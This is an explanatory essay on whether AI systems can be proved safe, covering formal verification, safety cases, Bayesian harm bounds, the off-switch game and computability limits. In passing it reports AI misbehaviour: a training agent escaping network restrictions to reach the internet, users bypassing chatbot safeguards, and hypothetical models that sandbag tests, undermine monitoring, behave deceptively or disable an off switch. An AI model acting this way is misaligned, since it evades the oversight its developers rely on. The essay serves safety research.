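# Can AI systems be proved safe, and what does the answer imply for research priorities?

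## What does it mean to prove that an AI system is safe?

A proof of safety for an AI system is a mathematical argument that the system cannot cause precisely described harms, as long as stated assumptions hold. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, do not have such proofs. They rely mainly on tests, giving a model many requests and scoring its behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when a developer calls a new model safer than the last one, the claim means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built, and it is only as sound as those tests. Some researchers want more than test results and look to formal verification, a branch of computer science in which people prove by deduction that a system has a stated property in every case covered by their mathematical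 description of it.

### Testing and proof

Suppose a small program in a hospital pump receives a requested flow rate, a whole number of millilitres per hour between 0 and 65,535, and sends a number to the motor. If the request is above 10, the program sends 10; otherwise it sends the request. The property we want is that the number sent never exceeds 10.

A tester tries 3, 10, 11, 500 and then a thousand different random values, and never sees a number above 10, which is real evidence that the limit holds. But suppose a programmer once added a line that lets the request 4,071 through unchanged, and forgot to delete it. A thousand random values out of 65,536 will miss 4,071 about 98.5% of the time.

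The proof works from the text of the program instead. If the request is above 10, the program sends 10. Otherwise, it sends the request itself, which is at most 10. There are no other cases, so the property holds for every request, including those nobody tried. If the program contains the forgotten line, there is another case, and the argument fails for that case.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* recounts that he acknowledged an exception, which is that a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by trying them all. A computer can run all 65,536 pump requests in a moment, but trying every input quickly becomes impossible as inputs grow. If a language model reads text in fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about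 10^94 possible prompts of only twenty fragments, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Testing is still worthwhile. A columnist in Communications of the ACM sees Dijkstra's line as a fantastic advertisement for it, since a tester's goal is to find bugs. The columnist complains that programmers treat "verify" as a synonym for "test".

### What a proof covers

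The argument above is about the number a program outputs, but what matters to the patient is the fluid that enters a vein. Extending the argument from the number to the fluid requires some more concepts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the terms used here and of the name for the best-known proposal for provably safe AI.

The system in the example is the pump program. In an AI product, it may include a trained model, the filters around it and the hardware underneath. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or effects are acceptable, for instance "the flow into the patient never exceeds 10 millilitres per hour". The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the pump, it could be a single line stating that the motor delivers exactly the flow rate the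 program sends it. The remaining assumptions, some of which people tend to forget to write down, include that the processor executes its instructions correctly and that no nurse connects a second pump to the same tube.

The last component is the verifier, which has to establish that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. If it finds a proof, it supplies a proof certificate, an object that a simple, trusted program can check to confirm the claimed property. Certificates help because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. For example, the factors 83 and 97 show that 8,051 is not a prime number. Finding them takes some searching, but checking them takes one multiplication, and the person who checks does not have to trust whoever did the searching, so an untrusted AI system could do it.

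The proof covers only these parts. If the manufacturer built the motor to read its input as millilitres per minute, the patient gets 600 millilitres an hour, and every line of the proof is still correct. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had this sort of gap in mind in 1977 when he warned a reader about bugs in some code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Course slides from the University of Washington (2014) quote his remark and recommend using testing, proofs and code reviews together, because none of them can guarantee quality alone.

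For AI systems, most of the difficulty starts with the specification and the world model. A natural specification would be that the system never takes an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed. Stating this mathematically requires definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to formalise in general, although theoretical proposals exist. The world model also has to be larger than the pump's, which needed only one line. A system that sends e-mails affects the world through what the recipients do next, so its world model has to include their behaviour.

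### Three strengths of claim

People who ask for "guarantees" for AI can mean quite different things. The strongest guarantee is an absolute proof that the specification holds in every situation the world model allows, as in the pump argument.

A quantitative guarantee is weaker. It is a proved upper bound on the probability of harm, given stated assumptions. Suppose a car has two separate sensors for detecting pedestrians, and each misses a pedestrian at most once in 1,000 encounters. If the failures are independent, the probability that both miss is at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. This deduction is as strict as the one about the pump, but its conclusion is about a probability. If fog blinds both sensors at once, the failures are not independent, and the best provable bound is only one in 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to a pair of AI models that screen requests for malicious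 content, but independence is harder to believe there, since two models trained on similar data may well overlook the same attack.

(A terminology note: Dalrymple and colleagues use "quantitative safety guarantee" more broadly. For them it takes in absolute proofs, proved bounds, and also estimates of a bound that get closer to the truth as computing power grows. Here it means the proved bound only.)

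A proved bound on a failure rate is different from an estimate based on a test record, though the two are easily confused. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, and ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million failure-free miles. The estimate also holds only while road conditions stay the same. The paper warns that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, which would make the earlier miles weak evidence of the current failure rate.

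The weakest and most flexible kind of claim is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as a tool with a history in safety-critical industries that AI developers are now taking up. A safety case can include a proof as one step, alongside others such as test results, a record of past incidents, or expert judgement.

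OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, provides the current example. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company now writes a safety case before any large run of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.) OpenAI published guidelines on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the contents under alignment training (alignment means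 making an AI system act as its designers or users intend), containment and monitoring, and notes that the guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training.

No program checks such a document. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants several senior managers to review it, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that each should be able to veto the run. This is sensible, but the managers would weigh the argument as a whole instead of applying a fixed rule to each step, as a proof checker does. They also have a stake in the answer, because they work for the company that wants the model.

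TheZvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. It has divided the question into four claims: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The claims depend on each other. For example, a clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence if the reasoning behind an attempt could have gone undetected. The main purpose of a safety case is to lay out such dependencies, and no theorem links the four claims to the conclusion that the system is safe.

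Like a proof, a safety case rests on premises that can be false. On 20 September 2026 an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs, which was supposed to use only stored web pages, found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. India.com's *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's incident report: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October after tightening its security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A formal proof resting on the same premise would have failed in the same way, so the incident gives no reason to prefer proofs to safety cases. Writing premises down still helps, because it allowed OpenAI to identify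 the one that had failed.

### Why trained networks are harder to reason about

The pump proof was short because somebody deliberately wrote the branch "above 10" into the program, and the proof could use that branch. The builders of a neural network don't write its behavior this way. They choose an arrangement of simple arithmetic units, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers that connect them (billions in a large language model) until the outputs score well on examples. The result is a definite program, and in principle one can write out what it computes, but no line in it corresponds to "refuse to help with poisons". Whatever produces the refusals is mixed in with numbers that serve many other purposes.

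Checking the cases one by one also becomes infeasible. In one common design, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a naive proof has to consider both possibilities for every unit. Even a very small network of a hundred units has up to 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. The property to be proved can be as hard to handle as the program. "At most 10" is much easier to define than "every photograph that contains a pedestrian", and people usually use a network that learned from examples because nobody could write the definition.

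Faults in a network can therefore stay hidden for a long time. Dalrymple and colleagues point to research on backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that only a secret trigger sets off. Without the trigger, finding a backdoor can be hard in the way that breaking a cipher is hard. The forgotten line in the pump program is a crude backdoor that anyone who reads the code will see. Faults can also escape notice when nobody planted them. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for several months before users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

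That example is old, but the pattern persists. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and later restored limited access. The company sees the episode as support for releasing models step by step and learning from each step. That seems fair for failures that a company can survive and study, but it is less reassuring where the first failure might be catastrophic.

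Testing also relies on a system behaving the same way in the test as it will in use. A capable model might be able to tell the two apart, which a pump program cannot do. Anthropic has worked through a hypothetical safety case for a model whose developers cannot rule out that it would deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, or undermine the monitoring. A good test result from such a model could mean that it lacks the dangerous capabilities or that it is hiding them, and more tests of the same kind will not show which is true.

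### Worst cases and averages

Most AI researchers measure how well a system does on average, because most AI research is about getting systems to do things. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) separates two ways that safety research differs, which people often conflate. First, a safety researcher has to show that a behaviour is absent, even when people try to produce it, while a capabilities researcher has to show that one is present. Second, a safety researcher has to bound the worst outcomes, while the usual benchmarks measure the mean.

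A success rate of 99.9% would be excellent in most of the field, but on a service that handles a million requests a day it leaves a thousand failures a day. Whether that is tolerable depends entirely on what the failures are, which the success rate doesn't show. An assistant that makes harmless mistakes in 1% of cases scores worse than one that helps to build a weapon in 0.01% of cases. The success rate is even less relevant when there are adversaries. The request 4,071 comes up once in 65,536 random requests, but an attacker who knows about it will send it every time.

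For comparison, Navaie cites commercial aviation's target, a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight. He does not propose this target for AI, which lacks the long accident records and stable conditions that make such a number meaningful. He concludes that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about general-purpose systems. He settles for research claims that outsiders can check, and does not offer proofs as a replacement for tests.

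By Navaie's count, the field is some way from even that. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. The sample is small and one person coded it, so it is weak evidence about the whole field. Navaie is working on a larger one.

Proof is appealing because a theorem can establish a worst-case claim, one that holds in every case. Testing can do that only when there are few enough cases to try them all. Can anyone produce such a theorem, or a proved bound tight enough to be useful, for the kinds of AI systems people worry about? If that turns out to be very hard, should researchers and funders put more effort into it because of what is at stake, or less because the effort may achieve nothing?

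## How would a provably safe AI system work?

Nobody has yet built a general-purpose AI system that comes with a proof of safety, but several groups have described how one would work. The designs share some authors and differ mainly in whether the theorem is about an AI's outputs, the code that a chip will run, an estimate of risk, or the incentives of an idealised robot.

### Guaranteed safe AI

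Dalrymple and colleagues put almost no conditions on the AI model at the centre of their design. It can be a neural network that nobody understands, because a verifier checks what the network proposes and blocks whatever it can't prove safe. Suppose the hospital pump now takes its orders from such a network, which proposes a dosing schedule for the next hour. The other parts could be:

- World model: each minute, the patient's body clears between 1% and 3% of the drug in the blood, and then the pump adds the scheduled dose.
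- Safety specification: the blood never holds more than 100 units of the drug.
- Verifier: a program that computes the highest level the world model allows under the proposed schedule.

The worst case is the slowest clearance, 1%. If the blood holds at most 100 units and the pump adds at most 1 unit, then a minute later the blood holds at most 0.99 × 100 + 1 = 100 units. The same reasoning applies to every later minute, so any schedule of up to 1 unit a minute is safe forever, however the network chose it. With a schedule of 2 units a minute, starting from 40 units, the level stays below 82 for the first half hour but could reach 112 by the end of the hour. The verifier would therefore approve that schedule for half an hour but reject it for a full hour.

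The world model here covers a range of possibilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people the same way, because human behaviour is too complex to predict exactly. The world model lists a set of things a person might do, and the verifier checks that the specification is met for each one.

In the formal definition, a world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the number falls in a permitted range. The theorem is therefore about a policy and a world model, not the actual patient. The definition tries to address this by requiring the world model to cover every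 future effect that matters to the specification, but the verifier can't check that requirement, so it remains an assumption. If a patient's failing kidneys clear only 0.2% of the drug a minute, a schedule of 1 unit a minute can still cause an overdose.

The rest of the design is meant to catch such cases. The AI proposes an output, the verifier looks for a proof, and the output takes effect only if it finds one. ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked, called a component that works this way a gatekeeper in its Safeguarded AI programme. While the system runs, a monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows. If the drug level rises faster than the model allows, a backup system takes over. The backup has to be trustworthy too, because switching off can be dangerous, as with the controller of a moving car. Approvals can also expire after a fixed time, so the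 verifier has less to prove.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked, regardless of feasibility.

| Component | Weak options | Intermediate options | Strongest options |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | None, or a black-box simulator learned from data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law (4); a specification that holds in all possible worlds (5) |
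| Specification (levels 0–7) | None, or the intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3); logical formulas in which neural networks recognise human concepts (4) | A complete encoding of everything humans might want (7) |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | None, or ad hoc tests | A search for failures that would cover every input if it ran forever (6) | A proved bound on the probability of failure (9), with a proof that people can read (10) |

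A very modest claim can still reach a high level. The original pump proof shows only that the program never sends a number above 10, but this holds whatever happens outside the pump, so its world model would count as level 5. Strong guarantees require a verifier of at least level 8, which searches for a limited time and provides a formula for how much it has left uncovered. One system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of the sensors and a looser one of the people nearby.

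Finding the proofs takes scarce expert labour today, and the plan is to have AI find them instead. One candidate is a system trained only on mathematics and computer science that can only add facts to a formal library. It would have little knowledge of the outside world and few ways to affect it.

### Proof-carrying code and hardware that checks it

A gatekeeper only helps if the AI runs behind it. Anyone who steals a model, or downloads a publicly released one, can run it without the gatekeeper. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to prevent this by building the check into the hardware.

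Tegmark and Omohundro start from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Nobody has to trust the program's author, so the author can be an AI. Finding a proof means searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length, but checking one is easy. The proof checker for Metamath, a large library of formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to shorten the search by splitting proofs into parts. A proof made of 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion candidates, but if it can be split into two separate halves of 20 choices, there are only about two million to search.

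Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so under their proposal most deployed programs would be ordinary code with a proof. A neural network would first learn how to do a task, and AI would then turn what it had learned into that code. Either a language model would write the code directly, or a second AI would take the trained network apart and extract its algorithm. (The second route relies on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.) Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are powerful because they are easy to train, and that after training, ordinary code could do the same job just as efficiently. They call this view controversial, and most of the proposal depends on it. They also concede that the first route may need an AI with general human-level ability, which would then exist before the safety method did.

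The hardware would run only code that comes with a valid proof. Secure chips would likewise enforce rules on other dangerous devices before they act. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage.

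The proposal requires two kinds of theorem. A software theorem would show that a program satisfies its specification in every case, assuming the machine executes it correctly. A hardware theorem would show that the machine matches its mathematical description, even under attack. The hardware goals include a proof that a device detects every physically possible form of tampering, which the proposal lists as an unsolved problem. The proposal also depends on every maker of powerful hardware in the world taking part, a political condition that no theorem can guarantee.

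### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provably safe systems are the only path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that people can control. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because even the largest computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They argue that a powerful AGI may well find that way and a malicious one will use it, so we need technology that can be proved safe.

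The inference about finite computers is correct for an isolated machine that we can describe completely, and it doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems. As with the pump's 65,536 requests, checking every case either finds a violation or proves there are none. So if the machine is safe, a proof exists, but we may not be able to find it or write it down, since even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states. A system may therefore be safe even if we search for a proof and fail to find one.

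The inference is weaker for properties that involve the outside world, because our description of the world is incomplete. If safety doesn't follow from the description, then there is some possible world that fits the description in which the system is unsafe. It need not be our world. Delete the 1% clearance figure from the pump's world model, and the proof no longer goes through, but the patient is in no more danger than before. (A description can also be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics may lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues would require the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate.)

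The existence of a flaw also doesn't mean that an AGI will find it. Any password can be guessed, so "no outsider ever gets in" is never strictly true of a system with a password. But a guess at a random 128-bit key succeeds about once in 3 × 10^38 attempts, and greater intelligence doesn't improve the odds of a blind guess. Computer security depends on flaws of this kind being too hard to find. The proof needed here is therefore of a bound on the probability that a flaw is found, and Tegmark and Omohundro call for methods of proving such bounds.

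They also acknowledge that an infrastructure could in theory be safe without anyone checking a proof, but they reply that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. This seems to me the strongest part of the argument, and it is a good reason to want proofs that a simple program can check. But it doesn't show that proof is the "only path" to controllable AI, because somebody still has to establish by ordinary evidence that the chip in the data centre matches the one in the theorem. The claim is true by definition if "controllable" means "guaranteed by proof", but the argument doesn't establish it if "controllable" means "safe enough in practice".

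### Bounding harm when the true theory is unknown

In the pump example, a person wrote the world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies what can be proved when an AI has to learn its world model from data and doesn't know which theory of the world is true. The AI uses Bayesian inference. It starts with a list of theories and a prior probability for each, then raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well and lowers the probability of the rest. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

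Suppose a laboratory robot is about to heat a mixture, and three theories remain:

- Theory A has a posterior probability of 90% and puts the risk of an explosion at one in a million.
- Theory B has 9% and puts the risk at one in a thousand.
- Theory C has 1% and puts the risk at one in two.

The average risk, weighted by these probabilities, is about 0.5%. If the robot's limit is 1%, it goes ahead. But if C is true, the real risk is 50%. A cautious robot would instead compare its limit with the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts. That figure can't be lower than the true risk as long as the true theory counts as plausible.

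The main theorem gives a rule for "plausible". The robot keeps a theory if it holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all likelier theories. The proof then has three steps:

1. Take 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. On average this quantity never rises as data come in, so it behaves like the price of a stock on which nobody can expect to make money. The chance that such a price ever grows a hundredfold is at most one in a hundred.
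2. More generally, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.
3. If α is smaller than δ times that prior, the true theory therefore stays among the plausible ones, and the highest risk among them is an upper bound on the true risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every action at every time.

The theorem allows the data to depend on what the AI did earlier. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler version for independent samples from a fixed source, in which, after enough data, it is enough to check the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted risk. But this version doesn't establish how much data is needed, and an agent that learns while it acts doesn't receive independent samples.

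Both versions assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and that the AI can compute the posterior exactly. Choosing α also requires a lower limit on the prior of the true theory, and nobody can identify which theory is true. If that prior might be as low as one in a billion and δ is 1%, α has to be below one in a hundred billion. A theory with almost no support could then block an action, and a long list of theories will usually contain one that predicts disaster.

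The paper's experiment shows this overcaution. An agent chooses among ten slot-machine levers for up to 25 turns, and the machine explodes if a payout is too high. The average payouts depend on a hidden pattern of ten yes-or-no features, so there are 1,024 possible patterns. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every action, so the agent avoided explosions but earned very little. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions. With values in between, it did about as well as the ordinary weighted average. The test was easier than a realistic case because the list of theories was certain to include the true one and was short enough for exact calculation. For realistic systems, Bengio and colleagues leave open how to approximate the posterior, how to find the cautious theory quickly, and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors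 in the risk estimate.

### How per-action bounds add up

A gatekeeper that limits the risk of each action doesn't necessarily keep the risk of a long series of actions low. If each action causes harm with probability at most p, the probability of any harm in n actions is at most n × p, whether or not the actions are independent. If p is one in a million and n is a million, this bound is 1, which gives no information. If the limit on p holds at every step given everything that happened before, the bound improves slightly to 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is still about 63% for the same p and n.

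With p at one in a billion, the bound over a million actions is one in a thousand. For a service that takes a million actions a day, the simple bound is about 37% after a year and exceeds 100% before the end of the third year.

Risk also accumulated across actions in the slot-machine experiment. One guardrail was given the true theory, but it still failed often when it accepted risks of up to 10% per action. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions at 10% each give a 93% chance of an explosion. The probability δ that the bound itself fails does not accumulate, because it covers all times at once. If the risk of each action is at most p, the total risk over n actions is therefore at most δ + n × p. If δ is 1%, the guaranteed limit on total risk cannot go below 1%, however strict the limit on each action.

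Absolute proofs don't accumulate risk in this way, but the chance that one of their assumptions is wrong can still grow over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably satisfies the specification in that model will satisfy it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed minimum probability of satisfying the specification falls to about 37% after a million steps.

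### LawZero's Scientist AI

The Bayesian bounds assume an exact posterior, but in practice a neural network would have to approximate it. If that network developed its own goals, it might underestimate risks on purpose. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. LawZero (2025) cited evidence that leading models were developing deceptive and self-preserving behavior.

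Its main project is the Scientist AI, a system that predicts what will happen without preferring any outcome. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three stages:

1. Software rewrites the training data so that most texts become records of communication. "The drug is harmless" becomes "this company claimed on this date that the drug is harmless". The system then has to explain why someone made the claim, instead of learning to repeat it.
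2. Training pushes a network, the Predictor, towards the Bayesian posterior given these data. The consequences of deploying its answers never serve as a reward, which rules out reinforcement learning aimed at future states of the world.
3. Separate code decides what to release. If answering would raise the predicted odds of harm by more than a set factor compared with staying silent, the system withholds the answer.

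The same predictions can serve as a guardrail for another AI that does act in the world.

The theorem is that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that would cause harm above a set threshold even with its guardrail in place. The argument is that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* argues that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident.

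Rarity alone doesn't support this conclusion, because training can easily find rare networks when it rewards them, as it does with networks that recognise faces. So the argument depends heavily on the second stage, in which nothing rewards harmful consequences. It also depends on how errors are related. Suppose harm requires underestimates on 50 questions, each with a probability of one half. The chance of all 50 is about one in 10^15 if they are independent, but one half if a single general tendency towards optimism produces them all. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect the errors to be closer to independent, but the theorem assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare.

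The guarantee is also relative to the ideal posterior. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, an honest Predictor will miss it, and the guarantee still holds. It doesn't cover honest mistakes from a lack of data or computing power, or deliberate misuse. The first stage exists only as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the work as a formal safety case, while the paper calls its two main arguments "semi-formal", which seems more accurate. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one component of a larger arrangement that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

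### Assistance games and the off switch

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, has long argued for "provably beneficial" AI. In his approach, the AI's goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. Mathematically, this is an assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it, so the robot has to learn from what the human does.

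*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0.

Suppose a gardening robot considers felling a tree. It estimates an 80% chance that the owner values this at +10 and a 20% chance that the owner values it at −20. Felling the tree without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks, and the owner always decides correctly, it fells the tree only if the owner values this at +10, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Asking is best, even though the robot estimates that felling the tree is probably right.

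The theorem generalises this. If the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when it doesn't harm her interests, then waiting is never worse for the robot than its alternatives. If the robot also assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, waiting is strictly better. The proof of deference therefore assumes a rational human and an uncertain robot. If the robot is certain of U, it gains nothing by waiting, and waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

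People make mistakes, which changes the result. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 8 − 12e, so the gardening robot defers as long as e is below one third. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the tree should go, acting at once is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it acts without asking once the error rate reaches 2%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

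Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here Δ is the advantage of waiting over the best alternative, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The slope π′ measures how strongly her decision responds to U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and a responsive human favour waiting. Waiting is less attractive when the robot's estimate strongly favours one choice, because overruling it by mistake then loses more value. Sometimes the robot shouldn't defer to the human. For example, an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

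A designer can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance in which too much certainty weakens the robot's incentive to defer and too much uncertainty makes it inefficient. The model is also limited to one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself.

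The theorem is about an idealised agent that maximises the human's utility. To apply it to a trained network, someone would have to show that the network is such an agent. As one way to connect the two, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using the assistance game as a specification and having a verifier check that the AI is provably beneficial to the human within it. The world model would then need a theory of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, including when they make mistakes.

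## Do results in computability and complexity rule such proofs out?

Most of the designs above need a verifier that can recognise safe programs or safe outputs. Mathematicians have known since 1936 that no method can answer certain questions correctly for every program, and several writers conclude that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI. The theorems they rely on are correct, but most of them concern a verifier that must work for every possible system. A designer only needs one that works for the system they choose to build.

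### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. For example, a program of a few lines can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Whether it ever stops depends on whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to settle for more than 250 years.

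The halting problem asks for a single procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether the program would halt on that input. Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists:

1. Suppose somebody has one, called Halt.
2. Write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program P and uses Halt to find out whether P halts when its input is its own text. Contrary then does the opposite. If the answer is yes, it loops forever, and if the answer is no, it stops.
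3. Give Contrary its own text. If Halt answers that Contrary will stop, Contrary loops forever. If Halt answers that it will loop, it stops. Halt is wrong in both cases.

Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what a program does, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack, such as never outputting a number above 10. Properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, are still easy to check, but safety depends on behaviour.

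### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same reasoning to harm. Suppose a procedure called Harm could decide, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Someone who wants to know whether a program T halts on an input I could then build a two-step program:

1. Run T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anything.
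2. Run HarmHumans, a routine that certainly harms people.

The second step happens only if the first one finishes, so the combined program harms people exactly when T halts on I. Applying Harm to the combined program, without running that program, would therefore solve the halting problem for T and I. No algorithm can solve that problem in general, so Harm can't exist.

To extend the argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program on any input and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. They conclude that perfect containment is incomputable, and that in practice we can at best hope for a small but nonzero error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful.

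That conclusion about errors holds only for a checker that must always answer yes or no. A gatekeeper that can also answer "don't know" and block the program can avoid all false approvals, so its only errors are refusals of safe programs. A gatekeeper that refuses everything also meets this standard, but it is useless. The theorem implies that a gatekeeper for arbitrary programs will refuse some safe ones, but it doesn't establish how many of those anyone would have wanted to run.

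Better proof search can't eliminate all of these refusals. Suppose every harmless program had a proof of harmlessness in some reliable proof system. We could then simulate any program while going through all possible proofs. Eventually we would find either harm or a proof, so Harm would exist after all. Some harmless programs therefore have no such proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that a missing proof implies a possible violation holds for machines with finite memory, but not for idealised programs with unlimited memory.

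### The reply from Cambridge

A month after the paper was published, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk pointed out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while designers care about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

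Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated something like this. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they expect superintelligent machines to use Turing-complete languages, which can express any computation, and to take the state of the world as input, because solving problems like epidemics and poverty requires it. CSER replies that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that even an AI better than humans at every routine human task wouldn't need to run them.

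The reply is right about the logic. The pump program could also be written in a Turing-complete language, and its proof would be just as short. The engineering point is less reassuring now than in 2021, because AI agents routinely write and run new programs. A gatekeeper could demand a proof for each one, but how much its refusals hinder the agent would then depend on how often the agent needs a program whose safety is hard to prove. CSER also claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle. That may be true, but the Goldbach program shows that a very short and natural program can be unpredictable in practice. The reply acknowledges that the unintended consequences of complex programs are a serious source of risk.

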